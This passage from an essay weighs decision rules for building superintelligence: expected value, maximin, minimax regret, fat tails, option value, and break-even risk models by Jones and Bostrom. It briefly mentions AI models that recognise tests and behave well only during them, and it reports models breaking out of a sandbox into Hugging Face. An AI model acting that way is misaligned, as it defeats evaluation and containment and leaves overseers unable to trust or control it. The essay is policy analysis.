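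Gowers calculates that mathematicians could save over eight million expected lives by lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The starting risk doesn't affect the result, since going from 10% to 9.9% saves as many expected lives as going from 50% to 49.9%. If 100 mathematicians contribute equally, each lowers the risk by one in 100,000, saving about 80,000 expected lives.

A single donor's effect on the risk is smaller still. Suppose $10 billion spent on safety would lower the risk by one percentage point. On average, each $100 would lower it by one in ten billion, saving 0.8 lives in expectation. Yudkowsky explains that a probability this small doesn't make the donation a case of Pascal's mugging, because any large project that either succeeds or fails has a small chance of depending on one more dollar. The reasoning would be Pascalian only if the *whole project* had a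 tiny chance of working and its supporters used the size of the prize to end the discussion. Similarly, one ballot rarely decides an election, even though the election will certainly have a winner.

These calculations depend on how good the reason is for thinking that an action helps. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer, on the grounds that everyday actions have a minute chance of affecting humanity's future. But nobody has any reason to think that buying the pint would do more good than harm, so the possible benefits and harms roughly cancel out. The case for safety research is stronger because people can explain how it would help, but some of it may also make AI more capable or make companies more willing to take risks. If a project has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same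 amount, the average reduction is only 0.01 points, a tenth of what Gowers assumed.

### Plans that will probably fail

In a 2022 post about "death with dignity", Yudkowsky applied this kind of reasoning to a situation he considered almost hopeless. The title was partly a joke, but he meant the argument seriously. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, summarises it in three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because aligning AI is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible plan; people should therefore try to raise the log odds of survival; and they should do so in the spirit of dying with dignity.

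Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, so every doubling of the odds is an equal step. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% earns as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%. This encourages people who think the situation is desperate, because work that will almost certainly not save anyone can still count as progress. But the first improvement adds one percentage point and the second almost 17, so log odds are a poor guide to how many lives an effort saves.

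The difference matters when people are unsure how likely survival is. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the probability of survival is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 50%, and a project would double the odds of survival in either case. After weighting each case by its likelihood, the project adds about 0.8 percentage points from the first case and 3.3 from the second. Most of its value comes from the possibility that the pessimists are wrong, so even a convinced pessimist should give weight to plans that suit a better outlook.

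Yudkowsky answers that people who plan around a hopeful assumption tend to forget that it is an assumption. Reality may well turn out better than expected, but probably not in the particular way a plan requires. A plan that requires three independent pieces of luck, each with a 20% chance, has less than a 1% chance of working. This is a good argument against relying on such a plan, but it doesn't justify giving the plan less weight than its small chance of success warrants.

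The reply accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument and objects to the third. Its author finds talk of dying demotivating and prefers an expression from card games, that a losing player should "play to their outs", the few cards that could still win the game. Others worried that this advice would encourage people to do crazy or violent things. It is sound for a card player, who has nothing more to lose, but outside a game a desperate gamble can destroy trust and cooperation that other plans need. People who feel desperate are also bad at judging whether a small effect will be positive.

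Whether a long shot deserves support depends on what else the same people could do. Suppose a team of 100 researchers could try a method with a 5% chance of removing 20 percentage points of risk, an average of 1 point. They could instead improve monitoring, with a 60% chance of removing 3 points, an average of 1.8. If they can do only one, they should choose monitoring. If the long shot would remove 40 points, it would be the better choice, despite its 95% chance of failure. If it needs only ten people, and losing them would reduce the average benefit of monitoring by 0.2 points, the team should do both. Gowers reports that Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than mathematics, especially in the short term. But few of the mathematicians at Tsimerman's institute could negotiate a treaty instead, so this is not a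 strong objection to their work there.

A weak plan does the most harm when people treat it as permission to go ahead. Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a safety plan that will probably fail reduces this to 9.5%. Without the plan, the company would have waited for better methods and faced a total risk of 4%, including the dangers of waiting. If the company builds now because of the plan, the risk rises by 5.5 points, even though the plan works as well as the researchers said it would. The company was wrong to treat the plan as a reason to start, though the researchers were right to pursue it.

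## Rules for choosing when the probability is low and uncertain

Someone who refuses to ignore a small chance of catastrophe still has to decide how much weight to give it. Expected value is the usual guide, but nobody knows the probability that a superintelligence would be dangerous with any precision. Statisticians, philosophers and economists have proposed rules that need only a rough probability, or none. An invented example shows where these rules disagree:

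| | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −10,000 |
| Delay | 60 | 50 |

The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the world. A safe system is worth 100 if it is built now but only 60 after a delay, because people go without its benefits in the meantime. A world that never builds superintelligence is worth 50. If the system is dangerous, people lose everything by building it now, but with a delay they discover the danger in time and never build it, so the outcome is worth 50.

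If p is the chance that the system is dangerous, the expected value of building now is 100 − 10,100p, and that of delaying is 60 − 10p. The two are equal when p is 40/10,090, or about 0.4%. At 0.1%, building now is worth 89.9 and delaying 60. At 1%, building now is worth −1 and delaying 59.9. Someone who maximises expected value therefore needs to know only whether p is above or below about 0.4%. Real estimates of the benefits would give a different threshold.

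### Assuming the worst

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of building now is −10,000 and the worst outcome of delay is 50, so maximin favours delay whether the chance of danger is 50% or one in a trillion. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in the 1940s, and the philosopher John Rawls made it famous in 1971.

Rawls thought the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst-case outcome, suited only special circumstances. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, lists three: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. In Gardiner's example, one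 option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should take the second, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of getting shot.

Superintelligence plainly meets the third condition, that the worst outcome is catastrophic. It is much less clear that it meets the second, that people care little about gains above the worst case. A person with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the difference between 50 and 100. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. If people don't care about the gains, the rule is almost trivial, since anyone would pay a dollar to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe.

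The first condition is doubtful too. Gardiner says the threat has to be realistic, but nobody can judge that without some idea of its probability. Someone who follows this version of maximin needs a rough probability to decide which threats to consider, and then has to disregard it. Suppose experts agree that the chance of danger is between 0.02% and 0.05%. Building now is then worth at least 94.9 in expectation, compared with 60 for delay, but maximin still favours delay.

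Maximin also works badly when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with as many lesser disasters that have probabilities of up to 90%. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything it had on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left to prevent a terrible event that was almost certain. Sunstein also thinks two past uses of the rule now look badly out of date, Gardiner's application to genetically modified crops and the philosopher Jon Elster's to nuclear power.

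### Minimising regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different rule in 1951, and the economist Charles Manski has defended it for public policy. The rule is *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Regret* is the difference between what someone gets and the best they could have got in the same circumstances. If the system is safe, people who delayed get 60 when they could have had 100, a regret of 40. If it is dangerous, people who built it get −10,000 when they could have had 50, a regret of 10,050. Minimax regret therefore means choosing delay, again at any probability.

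Unlike maximin, this rule counts missed benefits as well as losses, so it doesn't automatically favour caution. Suppose a safe system built now were worth 20,000 instead of 100. The largest regret would be 19,940 from delay and 10,050 from building now, so the rule would favour building now even if there were a 90% chance that the system was dangerous. At that probability, the expected value is −7,000 for building now and 51 for delay.

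Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result. We can add to the original table a wilder plan worth 20,000 if the system is safe and −20,000 if it is dangerous. The largest regret is then 20,050 for the wilder plan, 19,940 for delay and 19,900 for building now. Building now becomes the recommended choice, although its outcomes and those of delay have not changed. A company could take advantage of this by adding a more reckless project than its own to the comparison.

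### Extra weight for catastrophe

Sunstein has long argued for a rule milder than maximin. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators take special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for these precautions. People often fail to appreciate how large the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss is, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future, and sometimes nobody can supply a probability.

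The first two reasons are about correcting mistakes, so they support what a careful calculation of expected value would already recommend. Only the third clearly supports more caution than that. One way to be more cautious is to count a catastrophe as twice as bad as it otherwise seems. Changing −10,000 in the table to −20,000 lowers the probability above which delay is the better choice from 0.4% to 0.2%. This rule is stricter than expected value but, unlike maximin, still allows building if the danger is small enough.

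Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. In the 2024 essay, he suggests that regulators who have no probabilities ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by guarding against it. Suppose one option leads to 10 or −5 and another to 15 or −6. If the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters, there is little reason to give up the chance of 15, but if it is a matter of life and death, the first option looks much better.

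In the decision table, the worst cases differ by 10,050 and the best cases by 40, so answering Sunstein's questions leads to delay without any need for a probability. If a safe system built now were worth 20,000, both differences would be very large and the questions would no longer settle the choice. Sunstein accepts that no simple rule covers the hardest cases, but he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent. He accepts ("so be it") that people may then take too many precautions.

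### Losses without a limit

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman identified a different problem, which affects expected value itself. For disasters outside the range of past experience, researchers have too little data to rule out that the spread of possible outcomes is much wider than it looks. When they allow for this, the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as the outcomes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a *fat tail*.

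Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it one-fifth as likely. The first loss contributes 10 to the expected loss, the next 20, the next 40, and so on without end. If each tenfold increase made the loss one-twentieth as likely instead, the contributions would be 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and would never add up to more than 20. Disasters become rarer as they get larger in both cases, but the expected loss is finite only in the second.

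Weitzman's *dismal theorem*, as the economist William Nordhaus (2010) summarises it, says that under certain conditions society has an indefinitely large expected loss from unlikely disasters, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot be applied. Weitzman's example was global warming. He used 22 studies to estimate a roughly 1% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, before counting the gases that thawing soils might release. He called his final estimates "unbelievably crude", but argued that an analysis that ignores such outcomes may miss most of what matters.

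Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but that his theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. The theorem requires a probability distribution whose tail stays fat indefinitely, and losses with no upper limit. If the worst possible outcome is finitely bad, the expected loss is finite. No outcome in the decision table is worse than −10,000, so the theorem does not apply.

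Weitzman also needed to limit the loss before the model could guide a decision. He set the limit using a value for the survival of civilisation, similar to the value economists put on a human life, and found that the analysis depended critically on it. The −10,000 serves the same purpose here. With that value, delay is the better choice above a probability of 0.4%. The threshold would be 0.04% with −100,000 and 3.7% with −1,000. People who disagree about how bad extinction would be, for instance because only some of them count future generations, can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more on the probability at which delay becomes the better choice.

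Nordhaus is right that Weitzman's dismal theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending on every conceivable disaster. Its more useful lesson for AI is that analysts shouldn't drop the most extreme outcomes just because they have little data on them. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their formal version.

### A range instead of a single probability

Many people would be uncomfortable giving one number for the chance of danger but willing to give a range, such as 0.1% to 5%. Sunstein calls this *bounded uncertainty*, and philosophers speak of *imprecise probabilities*. For that range, the expected values are:

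| | If the chance of danger is 0.1% | If it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 89.9 | −405 |
| Delay | 60.0 | 59.5 |

Building now has the higher expected value at one end of the range and delay has the higher expected value at the other, so comparing expected values doesn't settle the choice. This is only because the range includes 0.4%. If the range were 1% to 5%, delay would be better across the whole range, and nobody would need a more exact figure. Sunstein calls this kind of check break-even analysis and recommends it whenever regulators can put bounds on what they don't know.

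When the range includes the dividing line, there are several ways to choose. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an option is permissible if it has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. This rule permits both building now and delaying, which reflects the evidence accurately but doesn't help someone who has to choose between them. The economist Truman Bewley suggested keeping to the status quo unless a change is better at every probability in the range. This would decide the question if people agreed on what the status quo is, but a regulator may think it is a world without superintelligence, while a company may think it is its existing plan to build one.

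In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal defence of a more cautious rule. The chooser finds each option's lowest expected value across the range of probabilities, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. This *worst-expectation rule* favours delay, because the lowest expected value is −405 for building now and 59.5 for delay. Unlike maximin, it can also favour building. If the range were 0.1% to 0.3%, the lowest expected value of building now would be 69.7.

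The result depends heavily on the most worried person whose opinion counts. If one more adviser extends that second range to 0.5%, the lowest expected value of building now drops to 49.5 and the recommendation changes to delay, even if a hundred other advisers think 0.5% is far too high. A less extreme rule gives some weight to both ends of the range. With the original range of 0.1% to 5%, this rule favors building now only if the pessimistic end gets less than about 6% of the weight. Choosing that weight is a lot like choosing a probability, which the range was meant to avoid.

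### Plans that work in many futures

American agencies have had to justify major regulations with cost-benefit analysis since 1981. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) points out that this is much harder when nobody can quantify the probabilities, and that decision scientists have not agreed on an alternative. One candidate is *robust decision-making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed for problems such as long-term water supply. Analysts simulate a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan to handle those conditions and test it again. They aim for a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it is not the best plan for any of them.

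Suppose a company could build in stages and stop if tests revealed a danger. A safe system would be worth 85, because building in stages takes time. If the tests caught 95% of dangerous systems, a dangerous one would be worth 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 10,000, or about −453. The expected value of this plan is 84.5 when the chance of danger is 0.1% and 58.1 when it is 5%. At both ends of the range, the plan is at most about six units below the better of the two original options, so people who disagree about the probability could all accept it.

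The next step is to look for what would make the staged plan fail. If the tests caught only half of dangerous systems, the plan's expected value at a 5% chance of danger would fall from 58.1 to −168. The choice therefore depends much more on how good the tests are than on where the probability falls within the range. People can study how good the tests are, but models that recognise tests may behave well only during them.

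A policy recommendation can hold across a wide range of probabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a model of AI development to examine, among other things, where the computing power for safety research should come from. The answer is the same whether the model starts from a 75% or a 25% probability of catastrophe, although the calculated risk is about 51% in the first case and 14% in the second. People with very different credences could therefore agree on that policy while still disagreeing about whether to build at all.

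Robust decision-making still requires analysts to choose which futures to simulate and how bad a result they will tolerate. No plan to build will look robust if they include a future in which every safeguard fails, but leaving that future out means treating its probability as close to zero.

### When delay can also end in catastrophe

So far delay has always been safe. In reality, a reckless rival might build a dangerous system while a careful developer waits, or people might suffer some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, that a safe superintelligence would have prevented. A third column covers these cases:

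| | System is safe | System is dangerous | System is safe, but delay leads to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −10,000 | 100 |
| Delay | 60 | 50 | −10,000 |

Both options now have a worst outcome of −10,000, so maximin favours neither. If the worst outcome of delay were −10,001, maximin would favour building now, and if it were −9,999, maximin would favour delay. It would be absurd to decide humanity's future on a difference that small.

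Minimax regret switches to building now, because the largest regret is 10,050 for building now and 10,100 for delay. This is a poor reason to choose, since it depends entirely on a gap of 50 units between two catastrophes that are each about 200 times as large.

Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that strong versions of the precautionary principle rule out every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. People who cite the principle to stop AI development, or to speed it up, have usually looked only at the dangers of the option they oppose, whether that is building AI or going without it.

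When delay could also lead to catastrophe, the choice again depends on the probabilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system is dangerous. If there is a 0.3% chance that delay leads to catastrophe, delay is worth 29.7 and building now is worth −1. If that chance is also 1%, delay is worth −40.7 and building now is better. In general, delay is better only if its chance of catastrophe is at least about 0.4 percentage points lower than that of building now. A worst-expectation rule also requires comparing the two probabilities, because the choice now depends on which uncertain probability has the higher upper limit.

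The third column should include only catastrophes that delay causes. If a rival would build a dangerous system whatever the careful developer does, the loss occurs in both rows and is no reason to prefer either. The column is therefore likely to matter more for a single company than for a group of states that could stop every developer. Outsiders should ask for evidence behind a company's figure for this column, since the company gains by overestimating how reckless its rivals are.

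### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that simple comparisons undervalue waiting when a decision is irreversible and people expect to learn more. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land that can't be restored once it is developed. Preserving the land for now keeps both choices open, which gives preservation an extra benefit, its *option value*, even for someone who is not averse to risk.

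The original decision table's figures for delay include the benefit of learning whether the system is safe. Suppose the chance of danger is 0.45%. Building now is worth 54.5 and never building is worth 50, so someone comparing only these two options would build now. But waiting to find out, and then building only if the system is safe, is worth almost 60, so the chance to learn changes the right decision from building now to waiting.

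The value of waiting depends on people learning something and acting on it. If they would build after the delay no matter what they learned, delay would be worth only 14.7, far less than building now. A pause may therefore be worse than no pause if nobody does safety research during it, or if development will resume regardless of the results.

The value of waiting also depends on how many dangerous systems research during the delay would reveal. If it revealed only 90% of them, waiting would be worth 55.4, hardly more than building now. Maximin would also stop working, because delay could then end in −10,000 even without a rival or another disaster.

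Sunstein turns option value into an *Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle*, under which regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should sacrifice something to keep the ability to prevent it later. In the table, that sacrifice is the 40 units that people lose when a safe system is delayed. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, also notes that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time only moves forward. This includes losses from delay, such as the deaths of people waiting for a treatment. The argument for waiting is strongest when the loss it prevents is much larger than the losses it causes, and when research is likely to settle the question soon.

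### Learning over time and learning by building

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a new technology that spreads through the economy. It grows faster than the old technology, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, and some industries that adopted it would then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will occur, so more industries should adopt the new technology.

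In the main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is disastrous should fall to 8%, and after 40 years to 3%. If a disaster happens, half of the industries that adopted the technology can't give it up. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster, reaching every industry after about 40 years.

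If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. In the model, the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters less. Expecting superintelligence to bring enormous growth is therefore not necessarily a reason to hurry. When the possible damage is small relative to the benefits, however, faster growth favours faster adoption. Private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage.

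A "disaster" in the model means harmful uses such as disinformation or cyberattacks, which society survives, so these timescales are not a forecast for superintelligence. The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this may be wrong.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that adopting quickly can be better when some harms appear only in real use, because waiting doesn't reveal them. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 1 in each of two periods, has a 26% chance of also doing damage of 4 in each, and benefits and damage in the second period count for 90% as much. Without learning, nobody should adopt it, because the expected damage of 1.04 is slightly more than the benefit. But if everyone adopts it in the first period,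 they find out whether it is harmful. If they can then give it up, adopting has an expected value of about 0.63, compared with zero for never adopting.

If people can't give the technology up, adopting it everywhere is worth −0.08, but adopting it in about half of cases is worth 0.12 because they might discover the harm before expanding its use. Learning by use can therefore justify some adoption even when adoption is irreversible and the odds look slightly unfavourable.

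This is a strong argument for using AI systems whose failures people can survive. It doesn't apply to a failure that causes extinction or a permanent loss of control, because people would have no later chance to use the lesson. Those who would proceed can reply that people learn from weaker systems first. Researchers have indeed learned a great deal from the incidents of 2026, but the lessons may not hold for a system that is much better at hiding what it does.

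In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model people as learning both as time passes and as a firm scales up its technology, which it can't later scale down. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it gains more than society does if things go well, or suffers less if they go badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by setting an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far the technology can advance in each period and changes with new evidence.

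The regulator works out how fast it would advance the technology itself, given what it knows, and sets that as the maximum speed. The firm can go slower. Because the firm is more willing than society to take risks, anything that persuades it to slow down would also persuade the regulator, so the firm's private knowledge can only improve the outcome. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, reached a related result for learning by experiment alone, with a fixed tax and a strict quota on experiments.

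This kind of speed limit works even if the regulator knows little about the firm, but setting it still requires a probability that the technology is harmful and an estimate of how quickly evidence will arrive. Regulators who start with probabilities of 0.1% and 5% could set very different limits, and both limits would satisfy the theorem.

Koh and Sanguanmoo take no position on where the limit should be. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a lot. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in changed the evidence they had relied on, though it doesn't prove the letter was right.

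Testing a system in isolation before release is a more cautious way to learn by building. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator decide whether developers may release a system immediately or must first test it in a *sandbox*, a restricted setting. The regulator would then use the test results to approve or withdraw the system. In their model, this approach achieves the best outcome for society, while taxes on harm do not, partly because the regulator can't observe what developers expect. The proposal relies on the sandbox being much safer than release, which the Hugging Face break-in leaves in doubt for the most capable systems.

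## How high the chance of success must be before building superintelligence

Several economists and philosophers have tried to calculate the *break-even probability* for superintelligence, the chance of catastrophe at which building it and never building it are equally good. One minus that figure is the *required chance of success*. The main models treat catastrophe as the death of everyone and give it a value of zero. If the future is worth V₀ without superintelligence and V₁ with a safe one, building is better as long as (1 − p) × V₁ is more than V₀. The break-even probability is therefore

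p* = 1 − V₀/V₁.

If a safe superintelligence would make the future twice as valuable, building it breaks even at a 50% chance of extinction. If it would make the future only 2% more valuable, the break-even chance is about 2%. Published break-even chances range from about 2% to 97%, mainly because the models include different benefits.

### What faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10% but has a one-off chance of killing everyone. At 10% a year, consumption per person would be about 55 times as high as today after 40 years. Whether that justifies a serious risk of extinction depends on how much people who are already rich benefit from consuming more. Under *logarithmic utility*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people are. Other standard formulas cap wellbeing,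 so beyond a certain point more consumption barely helps.

Jones uses a typical American value for a year of life, about $250,000, which is six times what the average person consumes in a year. One formula that fits this gives each year a value of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. A year is worth 6 at today's consumption and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Jones also discounts the future by 2% a year, half for impatience and half because people have a 1% chance of dying each year. The total value of the future is then 325 with ordinary growth and 341.7 with AI, so the break-even probability is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would raise the total only to 350 and the break-even probability to 7.1%.

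Jones repeats the calculation for three formulas, which differ in how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| Value of extra consumption | Break-even if AI only speeds up growth | Break-even if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| Falls faster (the formula above) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Falls faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Halving mortality makes such a difference because it doubles life expectancy, from 100 years to 200 in this model. A rich person gains little from more money but a great deal from another 100 years of life. Under the formula above, the value of a future with AI rises from 341.7 to 458.

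The figures for wealth alone depend heavily on the assumed risk. In a simpler version of the model, people can run the AI for as many years as they like, with 10% growth and a fixed risk each year. They should stop once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the annual risk. If the risk is 1% a year, that ratio is 10. Under logarithmic utility, people reach it after 40 years, by which time they have run a one in three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is 5, and they should never switch the AI on, because a year of life is already worth 6 years of consumption. Jones made up both risk figures as illustrations, and nobody can measure the real risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

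Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends this version to include the 2% growth that would happen anyway. In a nearly logarithmic case with a 1% annual risk, the best running time drops from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk worth taking from about 31% to 14%.

Jones finds it unappealing that logarithmic utility would justify almost any risk of extinction for infinite wealth, and much of the economics literature uses utility functions with an upper limit. The lower estimates of acceptable risk, about 2% to 5%, are therefore more credible if AI brings only wealth. Hubinger's risk estimate of more than 10% is well above that range, and the benefits could offset a risk that high only if superintelligence also gave people much longer lives.

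### What longer life is worth

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes longer life as the main benefit. The paper compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal. It counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If superintelligence could keep everyone that healthy, they would live for another 1,400 years on average, and the break-even probability would be

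1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 40/60, or a third. An AI that cured many diseases but did not slow ageing might add about that many years.

In an online reply to a critic, Bostrom denied that this makes a 97% risk "acceptable". The calculation shows only that, under its assumptions, launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy at any risk below that level. He also says in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

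The 97% break-even probability of catastrophe depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. With a 3% discount rate, which Bostrom uses in later versions of the model, an expected 40 years are worth 18.2 and an expected 1,400 years only 32.6, so the break-even probability falls to 44%. Simply counting years also implies that people should be indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. Bostrom notes that few people would accept, even with an extra $10,000 for winning, so most people are evidently more cautious about their own lives than this method implies.

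### Building now or later

All these figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it. If people can make it safer by waiting, a risk below the break-even probability may still be far too high. A patient who would choose surgery with a 10% risk of death over no surgery should still wait a month for a surgeon who can reduce the risk to 2%.

Waiting exchanges one kind of risk for another. The *transition risk* is the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence, and the *background risk* builds up for as long as nobody does. Suppose the transition risk starts at 10% and falls at a continuous rate of 20% a year, which makes it 8.2% after one year. Suppose also that nothing matters except reaching a good outcome. The chance of doing so after waiting *t* years, with a background risk of *m* per year, is

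e^(−*mt*) × (1 − 0.10 × e^(−0.2*t*)).

The best date depends heavily on what counts as the background risk, *m*. If the aim is for humanity to survive, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, perhaps 0.1%. If the aim is for people now alive to survive, *m* is their yearly chance of dying, about 2.5% for someone who has 40 years left on average.

| Years of waiting | AI risk at launch | Chance that humanity reaches a good outcome | Chance that a person alive today does |
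|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 91.7% | 89.5% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 95.8% | 85.0% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 98.0% | 68.4% |
| 30 | 0.02% | 97.0% | 47.2% |

The best choice for humanity is to wait about 15 years and launch with a 0.5% risk, while the best choice for the people alive today is to launch at once. Both answers follow from the rule that waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk has fallen to *m*/(*m* + 0.2). This threshold is 0.5% for humanity and 11% for the people alive today, and the starting risk of 10% is already below 11%. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous superintelligence is and how fast safety research is progressing, yet disagree by 15 years about when to build it, because one gives priority to humanity's survival and the other to the survival of people alive today.

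The second answer isn't absurd, given the number of lives at stake. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 930 million in 15 years. Waiting 15 years lowers the AI risk by 9.5 percentage points, which in expectation saves about 760 million of the eight billion people alive. If a safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all ordinary deaths, and future generations don't count, waiting loses more lives than it saves.

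The best wait for humanity also depends on the background risk of extinction from other causes, which nobody knows well. If that risk were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the best wait would be under four years. If natural disasters such as asteroids were the only other danger, the best wait would be about 49 years, based on an upper estimate of one natural extinction per 870,000 years.

Bostrom adds the value of the years that people live before and after the launch. The formula in the paper gives these results for a transition risk that starts at 50%:

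| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

In the model, the best time to wait before launching is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed. It is short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when research is very fast, because the work is soon done. Launching can be the best choice even at a 32% risk of extinction if, for the people included in the model, the harm from ordinary deaths during each further year of waiting outweighs the benefit of added safety.

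In a later version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have an AI that is ready to become a superintelligence, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. Under this assumption, the best plan is usually to reach that point quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

This is the strongest argument for delaying deployment instead of development, but like testing in a sandbox, it depends on people being able to contain the finished system while they study it. A company delaying alone would also need a lead to give up, and Bostrom estimates that the current leader is a few months ahead.

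Bostrom lists many ways a longer pause could do harm. Development might move to less cautious countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI abilities jump when it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully. They make waiting less attractive in the model, but none of them shows that the right wait is zero.

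### How dangerous it is to stand still

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely, even if it raises the danger for a while. Suppose the world faces a 0.2% yearly chance of catastrophe until better technology makes it safe. If this takes 100 years, the total risk is about 18%. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the total risk is about 9.5%. If progress stops before the world is safe, the yearly risk continues and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

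They give a second reason to expect progress to help. As people grow richer, extra consumption means less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk might therefore rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have done. This pattern requires governments to respond sensibly to the danger.

The argument doesn't carry over directly to superintelligence, because the transition risk doesn't depend on how long people spend at each stage. If an experiment has a 5% chance of killing everyone, doing it ten years sooner doesn't change that chance, but never doing it avoids the risk. A newer version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that progress can be too fast if the yearly risk rises more than proportionally with the speed of experiments. For example, if doubling the speed quadruples the yearly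 risk and halves the number of years, the total risk roughly doubles.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high. This is a strong argument against giving up technology for good, but a weak one against delaying a single especially dangerous technology, because people could keep developing vaccines, disease monitoring and other defences in the meantime. The 2024 version states that its simplest result applies only when every technology that affects risk speeds up together. Speeding up AI but not work on its safety could make survival less likely.

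### Future generations

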